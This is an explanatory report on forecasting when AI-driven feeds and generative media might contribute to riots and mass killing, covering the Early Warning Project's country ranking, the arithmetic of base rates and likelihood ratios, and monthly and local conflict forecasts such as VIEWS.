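# Forecasting when AI-mediated information systems will contribute to mass violence

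## What has to be forecast, and why it is hard

Forecasters of mass violence try to identify places at raised risk of attacks on civilians before any killing starts. Most of their statistical models rely on slow-changing facts about a country, such as its population, its past killings and how harshly its government represses people. Other researchers study the rumours, threats and slurs that often circulate before one group attacks another. Much of this speech now reaches people through recommender systems, which select and order the posts, videos and accounts each user sees, and generative systems, which are AI models that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

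The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) describes a high-level discussion on 24 September 2026 in which the Centre, a UN human rights office and five governments considered the link between digital technologies and mass atrocities. In the Centre's view, these technologies can both enable atrocities and help prevent them.

Forecasting when AI-mediated information systems will contribute to mass violence means asking where violence is likely, whether an information system adds to it, and whether changing the system would reduce it.

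A good answer to one of these may not answer the others. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing, using 30 measures such as infant mortality, recent coup attempts and government censorship. None of these measures covers what people see in their feeds or how much AI-generated material they encounter, so the ranking can't show whether a feed is making matters worse in a given country. The ranking may still help, since a feed probably does more harm where groups already hate each other, but that is a separate claim that needs testing.

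Proving that a platform's ranking had contributed to a series of riots would not settle the remedy either. If the company changed the ranking, the same users might go looking for the same posts. Kalra (2025), an economist at Brown University, modelled a revenue-driven algorithm whose users pick posts according to fixed preferences. Kalra's simulations pointed to the limits of piecemeal regulation, "especially when user behavior is immalleable". A remedy can also work when an algorithm is not the cause. For example, a cap on message forwarding might slow a rumour that began in a market.

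Issuing a forecast also changes the situation. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper on models that inform decisions about people, treats launching a prediction system as a change of policy. On that view, evaluators should compare the results with what officials would have decided without the system. If a warning brings in mediators and the riot never happens, the forecast is scored as a false alarm.

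### How feeds and generated media might matter

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) explains that most recommender systems are designed to pick items that a user will click on, share or otherwise engage with, because engagement sells advertising. The most engaging item is sometimes also the most polarising, and much of the engagement often comes from small groups of unusually abusive users.

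Ranking can change what people write as well as what they read. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* describes an email that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, sent to Facebook in 2018. Peretti complained that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was spreading furthest, which gave the company a reason to make more of it. He blamed a ranking change that gave extra weight to comments and reshares.

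Generative systems affect the supply of propaganda. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* describes a Venezuelan campaign that put AI-generated news presenters into hundreds of propaganda videos, at a fraction of the usual cost. The same tools let a propagandist tailor a message to one reader's beliefs, or mix fabricated events with real ones so that the whole account looks like history. They also make it easier for people incriminated by real footage to call it fake, which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Many examples are more modest. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) used visual glitches to identify a clip of marchers carrying Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags as AI-generated. A fake march can make a movement look bigger than it is, though it doesn't directly incite anyone.

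There are four main routes from these systems to violence.

One way a system can contribute to mass violence is by spreading calls to attack a group, or justifications for doing so, to more people. Radio did this in Rwanda without any ranking algorithm.

False reports of an attack or an insult work faster. In 2014 a rumour spread on Facebook that two Muslim men had raped a young Buddhist woman in Mandalay, Myanmar. A mob formed outside the accused men's teashop, and two people died in the clashes that followed.

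Coordination here means finding accomplices. In a FREE Policy Brief summarising their work on Russia, Enikolopov and colleagues argue that social media make it easier to organise and to meet like-minded people, which matters most for illegal and stigmatised acts. *Social Media and Xenophobia* reports that wider use of social media increased ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalist sentiment was already high, and that the effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators.

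The slowest route to violence is through changes in people's attitudes. *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers re-ranked people's feeds on X and shifted their political attitudes by as much as attitudes in US surveys ordinarily change over several years. But most people with hostile attitudes never attack anyone.

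All four routes are hypotheses, and Myanmar, Ethiopia, the riots of 2024 to 2026 and the experiments on feeds each test some of them. The routes run at different speeds, which matters for forecasting. A rumour can produce a mob within hours, too fast for a model updated once a year to catch, while a drift in attitudes might show up in surveys long before anyone is hurt. Even the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, which argues that platforms do a good deal of harm, does not claim that social media are the main driver of conflict.

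### A riot is not a small mass killing

Communal violence is violence between groups defined by religion, ethnicity or a similar identity. It ranges from a single lynching to local riots to campaigns that empty whole districts. The most extreme form is mass killing, which the Early Warning Project defines as the deliberate killing by an armed group of at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians, targeted as members of a group, within a year or less.

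Riots and larger mass killings differ in kind as well as in scale. A riot needs a crowd, and often police who are slow to stop it, while a larger killing needs an organised armed group. A feed that helps a crowd gather may therefore contribute a great deal to a riot but make little difference to an army that already has its orders.

Published forecasts differ accordingly. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026* (2025) estimates the chance of violence around elections. Its single "risk index" adds the probability of severe violence to half the probability of limited violence (*Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026 Technical Report*, 2025). Bangladesh, with a 20.47% chance of severe violence and a 77.47% chance of limited violence, scores about 59.2.

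| Country | Any electoral violence | Severe electoral violence | Risk index | Place in the Early Warning Project's 2025–26 top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 96.89% | 85.88% | 91.39 | not in the top 30 |
| Guinea | 95.5% | 58.04% | 76.77 | 10th |
| Bangladesh | 97.95% | 20.47% | 59.21 | 18th |
| Ethiopia | 92.36% | 17.04% | 54.7 | 13th |

Bangladesh is slightly more likely than Venezuela to see some electoral violence, but only about a quarter as likely to see severe violence. Ethiopia ranks last of the four on the electoral index but near the top for mass killing, while Venezuela ranks first on the electoral index and is not on the mass killing list. Both forecasters could be right, because they are forecasting different kinds of violence.

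Deaths are hard to count in both large conflicts and small incidents. Good Judgment Open's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions*, which resolved forecasting questions about whether mass killings had occurred, had to assess South Sudan between October 2017 and September 2018. One database of conflict events listed 497 civilian deaths, while a later study estimated 23,922 total deaths from the conflict in those months. A forecaster who said "yes" would have been wrong by the first source and almost certainly right by the second. Many small incidents never reach the international press.

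The choice of outcome also affects how much a model can learn. According to the Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*, there have been too few genocides for a statistical model to find useful patterns in them, which is a practical reason to forecast the broader category of mass killing. Mass killings are more common, but still rare enough that forecast scores can be misleading.

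### Smoke alarms and rare events

Suppose ten of 1,000 flats catch fire in a year. The *base rate* of fire is 1%, the chance anyone would give a flat of burning before learning anything else about it. Every flat has a smoke alarm. The alarms sound in eight of the ten flats that burn and, because of burnt toast, in 99 of the 990 that don't.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real fires that set off an alarm, here 80%. *Precision* is the share of alarms set off by a real fire. Eight of the 107 alarms were, so precision is about 7.5%. Although the alarm is decent, more than nine in ten of its warnings are false because safe flats far outnumber burning ones.

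The *likelihood ratio* measures how much an alarm should raise the odds of a fire. The alarm sounds in 80% of flats with a fire and 10% of flats without one, so the ratio is 8. The odds of a fire are 1 to 99 before the alarm and 8 to 99 after it, so eight in every 107 alarms are right. In a building where 100 of the 1,000 flats burn each year, the same alarms would sound in 80 burning flats and 90 safe ones, and nearly half of them would be right. A warning sign can therefore be useful in a country already close to violence and nearly useless for screening every country in the world.

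This arithmetic suggests that combining risk models with speech monitoring could help. A second sign with a likelihood ratio of 8, on top of the first, would raise the odds to 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%. That holds only if the two signs' errors are independent. If both give false alarms for the same reason, the second adds almost nothing. Repressive governments and hateful speech often occur together, so some of this overlap is likely in practice.

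*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a forecast ranks cases. Suppose the alarms displayed a smoke reading instead of just beeping. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flat that burned had a higher reading than a randomly chosen flat that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. The beeping alarm scores 0.85 if ties count as half, the same as the figure in the Early Warning Project's 2020 analysis, *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*. AUROC doesn't take the base rate into account, so a respectable 0.85 is compatible with a precision of 7.5%.

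Accuracy, the share of all calls that turn out right, is misleading here. The working alarm is right about 899 flats out of 1,000, but the same alarm without a battery is right about 990. Forecasts of mass killing have the same problem. A new mass killing starts in about 1% of countries in any year, so a model that always answers "no mass killing" is about 99% accurate but misses every new case.

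### Cause, symptom or response

An information system contributes to violence if the violence would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. In Mandalay the rumour spread on Facebook, but rumours started riots long before Facebook, and researchers cannot tell from one case whether word of mouth would have caused the same riot. They need to compare similar towns with and without the system, or the same town before and during an outage.

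Choosing whom to compare is also hard, because social media can affect people who don't use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay notes that a person who quits social media still lives among politicians and publishers who write for it. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that peers passed hate speech from Facebook to front-line fighters who had no internet access. A study that compares users with non-users may miss such effects entirely.

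When online hate rises before an attack, it may have helped cause the attack. It may instead be a symptom, if an election campaign or a run of inflammatory news is driving both. Or people may be responding to earlier violence, and the next attack may have separate causes. A symptom is still good evidence for a forecaster, but it doesn't show how to prevent an attack, because removing a symptom leaves its cause in place.

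There is solid evidence that online hate rises in response to offline events. Lupu, Sear and colleagues (2023), in *Offline events and online hate*, classified 59 million posts from 1,150 online hate communities. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, racial hate speech in those communities rose by 250% within weeks and was still about double its earlier level at the end of the year. Antisemitic posts rose by 40%, though the killing had no obvious connection with Jews. de Kock and Hovy (2026), in *Triggered*, examined 36 events, most of them far-right or misogynist attacks, and estimated what activity on three forums would have been without them. Activity changed detectably after nine of the events on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and after one on Incels, a misogynist forum. The response is therefore real but inconsistent, and a forecaster cannot assume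 that every spike in hate was caused by an attack.

Statistical tests of which trend came first do not settle whether one caused the other. A common one, Granger causality, tests whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. De Kock and Hovy use it but warn that it shows only which came first, since an unseen factor may drive both. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025), which compared online demand for conspiracy theories with offline hate crimes, found a significant link for only a few theories, no clear causal direction, and some signs that the crimes came first.

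Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025), in *Online speech and communal conflict*, went further than most in trying to separate these explanations. They compared each day's hashtags on Koo, an Indian social network popular with Hindu nationalists, with the next day's attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten northern and central states. More attacks followed when "Jai Shri Ram" (glory to Lord Ram, a devotional phrase that attackers have also used as a battle cry) took a larger share of activity, and fewer followed when hashtags invoked Kabir, a 15th-century saint whom both communities can claim. Most of the posts were not hate speech, so a monitor that searched only for hate speech would have missed them.

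The researchers then ran the model backwards and found no sign that attacks predicted the hashtags. Cricket hashtags did not predict attacks. The link between the original hashtags and attacks also disappeared as internet outages spread through a state's districts, even though the team excluded shutdowns that officials had ordered to calm communal tension. The outage test is the strongest of the three, because if a national mood had driven both the hashtags and the attacks, the link should have persisted during outages. But outages could delay reports of attacks, which would produce a similar pattern. And the main analysis covers only 99 incidents, some of them harassment without physical violence, over roughly 5,300 state-days, so the backwards test could easily miss a modest effect. Schutte and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the hashtags affecting attacks, and accept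 that an observational study cannot prove it.

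## The Early Warning Project's ranking of countries

Every year since 2014 the Early Warning Project has estimated the chance that a new mass killing will begin in each country with more than half a million people. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the project. The Global Fragility Act of 2019 names the ranking among the lists that the US president can use to choose countries for long-term conflict prevention.

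### From past killings to a percentage

The Early Warning Project's researchers start with a list of past mass killings, going back to 1960 for killings by governments and to 1989 for killings by rebels, militias and other non-state groups. They add data on every country in every year and train a model to identify the countries where a mass killing was about to begin. They then use the model and the latest data to estimate each country's chance of a new mass killing over two calendar years, and rank countries by that estimate.

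According to the Early Warning Project's *Methodology*, the model uses more than 30 variables. They cover basic facts such as population and infant mortality, war and coups, human rights, government and the economy. Many are ratings from Varieties of Democracy, an academic project that scores countries on measures such as censorship and political killings. Each variable has to be public, regularly updated and available for nearly every country back to at least 1960. The team also avoids data that hindsight could have influenced. An expert who rates a regime's ideology after a massacre knows that the massacre happened, and a model trained on such ratings would do better on past cases than on new ones.

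The statistical method is logistic regression, which turns a set of facts into a probability. Each variable has a weight, and the model adds up the weighted facts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the chance of a new mass killing, the x's are the country's values on each variable and the b's are the weights. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the total on the right-hand side multiplies the odds. If a recent coup attempt had a weight of 0.7 (an invented figure), it would double the odds, raising a 1.6% chance to about 3% and a 10% chance to about 18%.

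An algorithm searches for the weights that best fit the historical record. With more than 30 variables and only one or two new mass killings a year, some combination of variables will fit the past by coincidence. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) describe this problem, known as overfitting, in *Genocide Forecasting*. Through trial and error, a modeller can get a very close fit with variables that turn out to be useless for predicting the future.

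Elastic-net regularization is a defence against it. The algorithm has to minimise the model's misfit plus a penalty for using large weights:

misfit + λ [ α Σ|b| + ½(1 − α) Σb² ]

The Σ|b| term pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, which drops them from the model. The Σb² term shrinks large weights and spreads weight among variables that tend to move together, such as several measures of repression. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α sets the mix of the two terms.

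The other defence is to train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. The team compared several algorithms this way and chose the elastic net in 2017 because it was about as accurate as the alternatives and easier to interpret. Factors associated with higher risk include a large population, past mass killings, high infant mortality, a coup attempt in the last five years, and political killings that a country's leaders approve or incite.

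Until 2017 the project forecast only killings by governments, and only one year ahead. The longer, two-year window gives officials more time to respond. It also helps the statistical modeling, because onsets are less rare over a longer period.

### Reading the 2025–26 list

The Early Warning Project published its latest ranking on 15 December 2025 (*Summary Handout*, 2025). Myanmar is first, followed by Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea. The Indian news site The Wire reported that the project put the chance of a new mass killing in India before the end of 2026 at 7.5%.

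The ranking for 2025–26 uses data on 2024, because most of the project's sources publish a few months after the year they cover. The ranking itself comes out late in the year, so the data were nearly a year old at publication and almost half of the forecast window had passed. Some events are recorded much later. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th in the previous ranking mainly because the team had only just recorded a mass killing that began there in 2019 (Early Warning Project, *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25*, 2024).

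Readers often misread the India figure. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* gave it as 75%. The actual estimate was 7.5%, which implies a 92.5% chance that no new mass killing begins in India in those two years. DT Next's *The red flags all around us* suggested that India was already well on the way to the threshold of 1,000 deaths, but it counted Maoist fighters and terrorists killed by state forces. The definition of mass killing covers only noncombatant civilians targeted as members of a group.

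India probably ranks second, behind Chad, among countries with no mass killing under way, as DT Next reports. The Wire reports that India ranks first, but the project's account of Chad a year earlier mentions no ongoing mass killing.

For a country where a mass killing is already under way, such as Myanmar, the percentage is instead the chance that a new perpetrator emerges or that an existing one targets a new group. It does not measure the chance that the current killing will continue or get worse.

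A country's rank can also change when its risk has not. The Wire reported that India ranked eighth for 2022–23 with an estimate of 7.4%. Three years later a nearly identical estimate put it fourth, so other countries' scores must have changed. South Sudan went from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 rankings, although its data had barely changed. The project traced the jump to minor adjustments in the model, so a one-year change in rank is weak evidence of a change in risk.

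Dramatic events do not necessarily raise a country's rank. In 2024 security forces in Bangladesh killed hundreds of civilians during mass protests. The project calculated that if experts rated political killings there as systematic and approved by top leaders, Bangladesh would rise from 13th to 6th and its estimated risk from 4.9% to 8%. In the next ranking, which used data from 2024, Bangladesh fell to 18th.

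The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number on It* calls the true probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" but defends giving percentages on the grounds that vague verbal warnings are less accurate.

### How often the model has been right

The fullest published test of the model dates from 2020 and appears to be the latest. The project has promised updated results. Its December 2024 report repeated that about two in three new mass killings begin in countries ranked in the top 30, but gave no new breakdown.

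By 2020 the Early Warning Project had counted only three new mass killings since it began forecasting, in Ethiopia, Myanmar and the Philippines. Two of the three countries had been in the top 30 of its ranking. Three cases are too few to evaluate the forecasts, so the team generated the ones its 2020 model would have made for each year from 1994. Starting in 1994 leaves out the unusual wave of mass killings at the end of the Cold War. The exercise produced 4,169 estimates, each for one country in one year, and 33 mass killings began in that period.

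| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Onsets in countries on the top-30 list | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Average risk score before an onset | 8% |
| Average risk score when no onset followed | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, flagging every score of 4% or more | 71% |
| Precision, flagging every score of 4% or more | about 5% |

The AUROC varied between roughly 0.75 and 0.95 over the period. The model's precision is low, with about twenty false alarms for every correct one at the 4% threshold, and no threshold produces more correct alarms than false ones.

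With only 33 onsets, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure runs from about 47% to 78%. The researchers also chose the algorithm using data up to 2015, so the replay was somewhat easier than real forecasting. For three of the twelve misses (Somalia in 2007, and Syria in 2011 and 2012), the model could not produce a score because data were missing.

A more serious problem for early warning is that 55% of the onsets happened in countries where another mass killing was already going on. A high score for such a country would surprise few diplomats. The test has no separate figure for countries without ongoing mass killings, the countries the project most wants to draw attention to.

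The project's record of real-time forecasts is encouraging but limited. In The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), the project's interviewee said that its early models had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the highest-risk countries before mass killings began there, but that there had been too few events to grade the forecasts with much confidence. The Independent reported that an early list also ranked Myanmar third.

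### What a flag is worth

The test results can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag should change the estimated risk for a country, starting from the base rate. The 33 onsets in 4,169 country-years give a base rate of about 0.8% a year, or 1.6% over two years. The average two-year estimate in the project's 2024–25 forecasts was also 1.6%. Across 168 countries, that implies 2.7 new mass killings in a typical two-year window.

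A sensitivity of 71% means that 1.9 of those 2.7 begin in flagged countries. If these 1.9 countries are 5% of all flagged countries, the model must flag 1.9 / 0.05, or about 38 countries. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Average two-year window | New mass killing | No new mass killing | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 4% or more | 1.9 | 36.3 | 38.2 |
| Scored under 4% | 0.8 | 129 | 129.8 |
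| All countries | 2.7 | 165.3 | 168 |

The model flags 71% of the countries where a mass killing is coming and 22% of the others (36.3 of 165.3), so the likelihood ratio is 71 / 22, or about 3.2. A flag raises the odds of a mass killing by the same factor, from 1.6:98.4 to 5:95.

These numbers are approximate, because the project rounds its precision to "about 5%". A true figure of 4.5% would mean 42 flagged countries and a likelihood ratio of 2.9, while 5.5% would mean 35 countries and a ratio of 3.6. Using the top 30 as the cut-off, with its 64% sensitivity, gives a ratio of about 3.7. A ratio between 3 and 4 seems a fair summary, which makes the ranking a weaker detector than the imaginary smoke alarm, with its ratio of 8.

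In the 2020 test, the average score was around 3%, roughly double the rate at which mass killings followed, so the model was overestimating the risk. By 2024 the average had fallen to 1.6%. A score at the 4% threshold may therefore be rarer and more serious now than it was in the test, and 38 describes the test period better than the current list.

The base rate may also be higher than 1.6%. The project's 2024 report puts it at about 1.4% of countries a year, or nearly 3% over two years. At the two-year rate, a flag with a ratio of 3.2 would be right 8% or 9% of the time.

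The ranking is still useful, because watching the 38 flagged countries instead of all 168 catches about seven in ten new mass killings. The rest begin in unflagged countries, which have a risk of about 0.6% each but are far more numerous.

A yes-or-no flag also treats a country at 10% the same as one at 4%. India's 7.5% is nearly five times the average estimate, so if the model's percentages are right, India's ranking is a stronger warning than a typical flag.

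### Earlier genocide models

The project's first forecasts drew on an influential 2003 model of genocide and "politicide" (the mass killing of political opponents) by the political scientist Barbara Harff. Harff worked with the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA commissioned to study why states fail. Her model covered countries already in crisis, through civil war or the abrupt collapse of a government, and predicted which crises would lead to genocide or politicide. It used six warning signs: past upheaval, past genocide, an exclusionary ideology among the rulers, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from one ethnic group, and little foreign trade.

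In *New Lessons Learned*, Hazlett (2011) re-examined Harff's model. Of the 126 crises in the data, 35 led to genocide or politicide. At Harff's threshold, the model flagged 26 of those 35 (74%), and 51% of all the crises it flagged led to genocide or politicide.

Harff's figure is far higher than the Early Warning Project's 5%, mostly because of the base rate. Some 28% of the crises in Harff's data ended in genocide, while only 1.6% of countries see a new mass killing in two years. The likelihood ratio of Harff's model is about 2.7, slightly lower than the Early Warning Project's. Harff's figure also comes from the same cases used to build the model, which makes the model look more accurate than it would on new cases.

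Hazlett found a more basic flaw. Harff had used data from the year before the killing for crises that led to genocide, but from around the start of the crisis for the others. A forecaster could not identify the year before a genocide without knowing when it would begin. Anyone who read the model's output as a risk for the coming year would also expect about eight times too many genocides, since fewer than 3.5% of crisis years were followed immediately by one. When Hazlett took all the data from the year before each crisis, past genocide and the ethnic make-up of the elite stopped being useful predictors.

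Harff's dataset consists mostly of political killings. Of its 35 episodes, 25 were politicides alone and only three were genocides alone. Hazlett argues that threatened governments often kill civilians to hold on to power, and that national measures of ethnic division may predict little because even a small group can carry out the killing. If so, a model of this kind could miss growing hatred between neighbours even where that hatred matters.

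From 2014 to 2016, the Early Warning Project averaged the results of three models. One followed Harff's approach, one used forecasts of coups and civil wars, and one was a Random Forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014) reports that in cross-validation the Random Forest had an average AUROC in the low 0.80s, compared with the high 0.70s for the Harff-style model.

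Goldsmith and Butcher checked real forecasts after the fact, which is rarer. Their Atrocity Forecasting Project had published a list of the 15 countries, out of 142, most at risk of genocide or politicide in 2011–15. The list ranked the Central African Republic first using data that ended in 2010, three years before the coup that brought the country to wider attention. The forecasts correctly identified between 33% and 50% of events, depending on whose list of events they were checked against. They identified four of the nine events listed by Genocide Watch, a campaign group.

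| Model | Cases | Base rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning Project, 4% threshold | Countries over two years | 1.6% | 71% | about 5% | 3.2 |
| Harff's model, as Hazlett re-examined it | Crises | 28% | 74% | 51% | 2.7 |
| Atrocity Forecasting Project, against Genocide Watch | Countries over five years | 6.3% | 44% | 27% | 5.4 |

The ratio in the last row is based on four correct forecasts. One more would have raised it to 7.4 and one fewer would have lowered it to 3.7, so it is weak evidence that the Atrocity Forecasting Project had the better model. The three projects also forecast different things.

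### What the ranking leaves out

The Early Warning Project's model identifies countries that resemble past cases of mass killing. The project says the model is not causal, so its weights can't show which policies would help. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular UN protocol on civil and political rights are more likely to see a mass killing, but the project warns that persuading them to sign would not necessarily prevent one.

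The model is also bad at timing. It tends to pick out periods of about five years when the risk is unusually high, because most of its variables change slowly. Sierra Leone's estimate stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003 and reached 25%, but no new mass killing began. The project points out that this was not strictly an error, since even at 25% the most likely outcome was that none would. But a government could hardly stay on alert for a decade, and someone deciding whether to slow down a social network during an election week needs a forecast for a much shorter period.

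The ranking excludes attacks on civilians in another country, such as Russia's in Ukraine, and riots and pogroms that kill dozens or hundreds of people, unless they grow into something much larger. Haiti ranked 96th for 2024–25 despite its gang violence, partly because it is in the Americas, a region the model treats as lower risk. The project also noted that Haiti's gangs had not systematically targeted a specific group of civilians, so much of the killing there would not fit its definition of mass killing.

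The model has no variable for social media or AI. The variables closest to online speech are its ratings of how free people are to discuss politics and whether the government tries to censor print or broadcast media. The project says dangerous speech might be a useful predictor, but leaves it out because no dataset meets its requirements.

Those requirements would be very hard for any measure of online speech to meet. Facebook did not exist before 2004, so a variable about it could not go back to 1960, and the algorithm would have only a few onsets to learn from. Hindsight would be a problem too, because researchers have looked much harder for hate speech in countries where massacres happened than in countries where they didn't.

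Recommender systems could still affect the ranking indirectly. If online incitement helped bring about a coup or a wave of political killings, those variables would reflect it a year or so later. But the model assumes that its variables relate to risk roughly as they have since 1960. If feeds now make a given level of repression or ethnic exclusion more dangerous than before, the weights would reflect that only after many years and many deaths.

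Some researchers, including Clionadh Raleigh, doubt that a global model is the right tool. Raleigh, a contributor to Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues' *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022), argues that such models impose a consistency on countries that does not exist, and that a focus on catastrophes leads people to neglect low-level threats. Raleigh would rather study each setting on its own terms.

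In the same collection, Quscondy Abdulshafi of Freedom House proposes combining the ranking with analysis of online speech. The Museum and Facebook would together analyse posts for signs of coming atrocities, starting with urgent cases that the Early Warning Project had identified. The ranking suits this role because it can narrow 168 countries down to a few dozen, and people who can see what is circulating could then judge the timing. Abdulshafi expects obstacles. Facebook might refuse to share user data or the technology that determines how posts spread, and the Museum, as part of the US government, might be wary of working with a company under scrutiny from Congress.

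## Monthly and local conflict forecasts

A platform trying to slow rumours before a riot would need to know which city to watch and roughly which week. The Early Warning Project's ranking gives only a country and a two-year window, but several research groups forecast at a finer scale. A leading example is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run together.

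### What VIEWS forecasts

PRIO's *VIEWS* produces new forecasts every month, looking up to 36 months ahead. They give the expected number of deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting with a government on at least one side, and the chance that deaths will pass certain thresholds. The forecasts cover countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, also squares of land about 55 km across.

The system combines many machine-learning models trained on past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. PRIO's list of inputs does not include social media. The *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) explains that the team uses only public data and publishes regular evaluations.

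PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Wars often last more than a year, so a forecast that repeated the previous year's ten deadliest countries would also get many of them right, though PRIO doesn't report how many. A better test would be how often VIEWS identified the countries that were new to the list.

The 2026 forecast shows how closely VIEWS follows recent events. Its projection for Sudan more than doubled in a month as the situation got worse, reaching 4,300 battle deaths. Researchers had already counted about 7,200 there in 2025, and PRIO accepts that the forecasts tend to be conservative.

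VIEWS also leaves out a lot of violence. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a rival model against it, reports about 10,000 conflict deaths in Mexico in the year to July 2025, the sixth-highest total in the world. Mexico isn't among the ten countries on PRIO's list for 2026, presumably because much of the killing there is between cartels. A riot between neighbours would be left out for the same reason.

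The Conflict Alert System (CAST) comes closer to what a platform would need. It belongs to ACLED, an organisation that collects data on political violence and protest. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the number of violent events in each province for each of the next six four-week periods, and the forecasts are updated weekly. They cover attacks on civilians as well as battles and explosions, but not riots, which ACLED puts in a separate category.

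### Why first outbreaks are hard

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured how quickly the risk of renewed violence falls after a conflict stops. They counted a conflict as starting in any month with at least one conflict death after a period without any. The chance that conflict will start again is close to 40% a month at first, about 0.5% after two years of peace, and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous conflict.

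Most onsets are therefore easy to forecast, but the forecasts add little to what a diplomat already knows. Mueller and Rauh tested whether the harder onsets could be predicted too. For each month from 2005 to 2020, they trained a random forest on the data available up to then and forecast the next month's onsets. One version used only the time since the last month with any conflict deaths, the last with at least 50 and the last with at least 500. Another used more than four million articles from newspapers and news services, which software had reduced to 30 topics such as trade, religion and terrorism.

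| Information used | AUROC, all onsets | AUROC, countries at peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In countries that had been at peace for a decade, conflict history predicted outbreaks little better than guessing, but news text still helped predict them. Before first outbreaks, the newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months and less about subjects such as the economy and trade, so a drop in ordinary news can also be a warning sign.

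Even so, a 0.2% base rate is so low that a warning as good as the imaginary smoke alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the risk for the coming month to only about 1.6%. There would be about 60 false alarms for every correct one. Mueller and Rauh still think these cases deserve the most attention, because a first outbreak can trap a country in repeated violence, and preventing one would have benefits for many years.

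The base rate is even lower for smaller areas. About 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) covers the 13,110 squares that VIEWS uses for Africa and the Middle East. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of these squares, or about 50, had any deaths in state-based conflict.

With so few cases to learn from, a model does best by predicting more violence near the last violence. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many. Its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. Schincariol's own method searches the historical record for conflicts that spread in a similar pattern. It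 predicted eight such squares and was more accurate than VIEWS overall, even though it used only data on past deaths.

### Finding the place but not the date

More detailed local data might solve the timing problem. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied Colombia and Indonesia because they have some of the best local data in the developing world. They collected two decades of records on violent incidents and hundreds of facts about each Colombian municipality and Indonesian subdistrict, most of which have a few tens of thousands of people. The Indonesian incidents included ethnic and religious clashes as well as fights over elections and resources. They trained several algorithms on earlier years and used them to forecast violence in the following year.

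The models were very good at finding hot spots, defined as places with at least five incidents in a year. Most of that success came from facts that do not change or that researchers had measured only once.

| AUROC for forecasts one year ahead | All data | Fixed facts only | Changing facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, five or more incidents | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.874 |
| Colombia, five or more incidents | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
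| Indonesia, sharp rise in incidents | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.783 |
| Colombia, sharp rise in incidents | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.750 |

Rugged terrain and distance from major cities were among the best predictors. These barely change from year to year, so a model that relies on them can't predict when an attack will happen. The models scored fairly well on sharp rises in violence only because some places are more prone to them than others. The models did poorly at predicting whether a place would be more violent than its own average. Data on rainfall, commodity prices and natural disasters rarely improved the predictions, even though other studies have found that such shocks cause violence.

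Facts that change over time became more useful when the models learned from every year in one set of places and forecast violence in another. This suggests that the historical record is still too short, and that forecasts of when violence will occur might improve as it grows.

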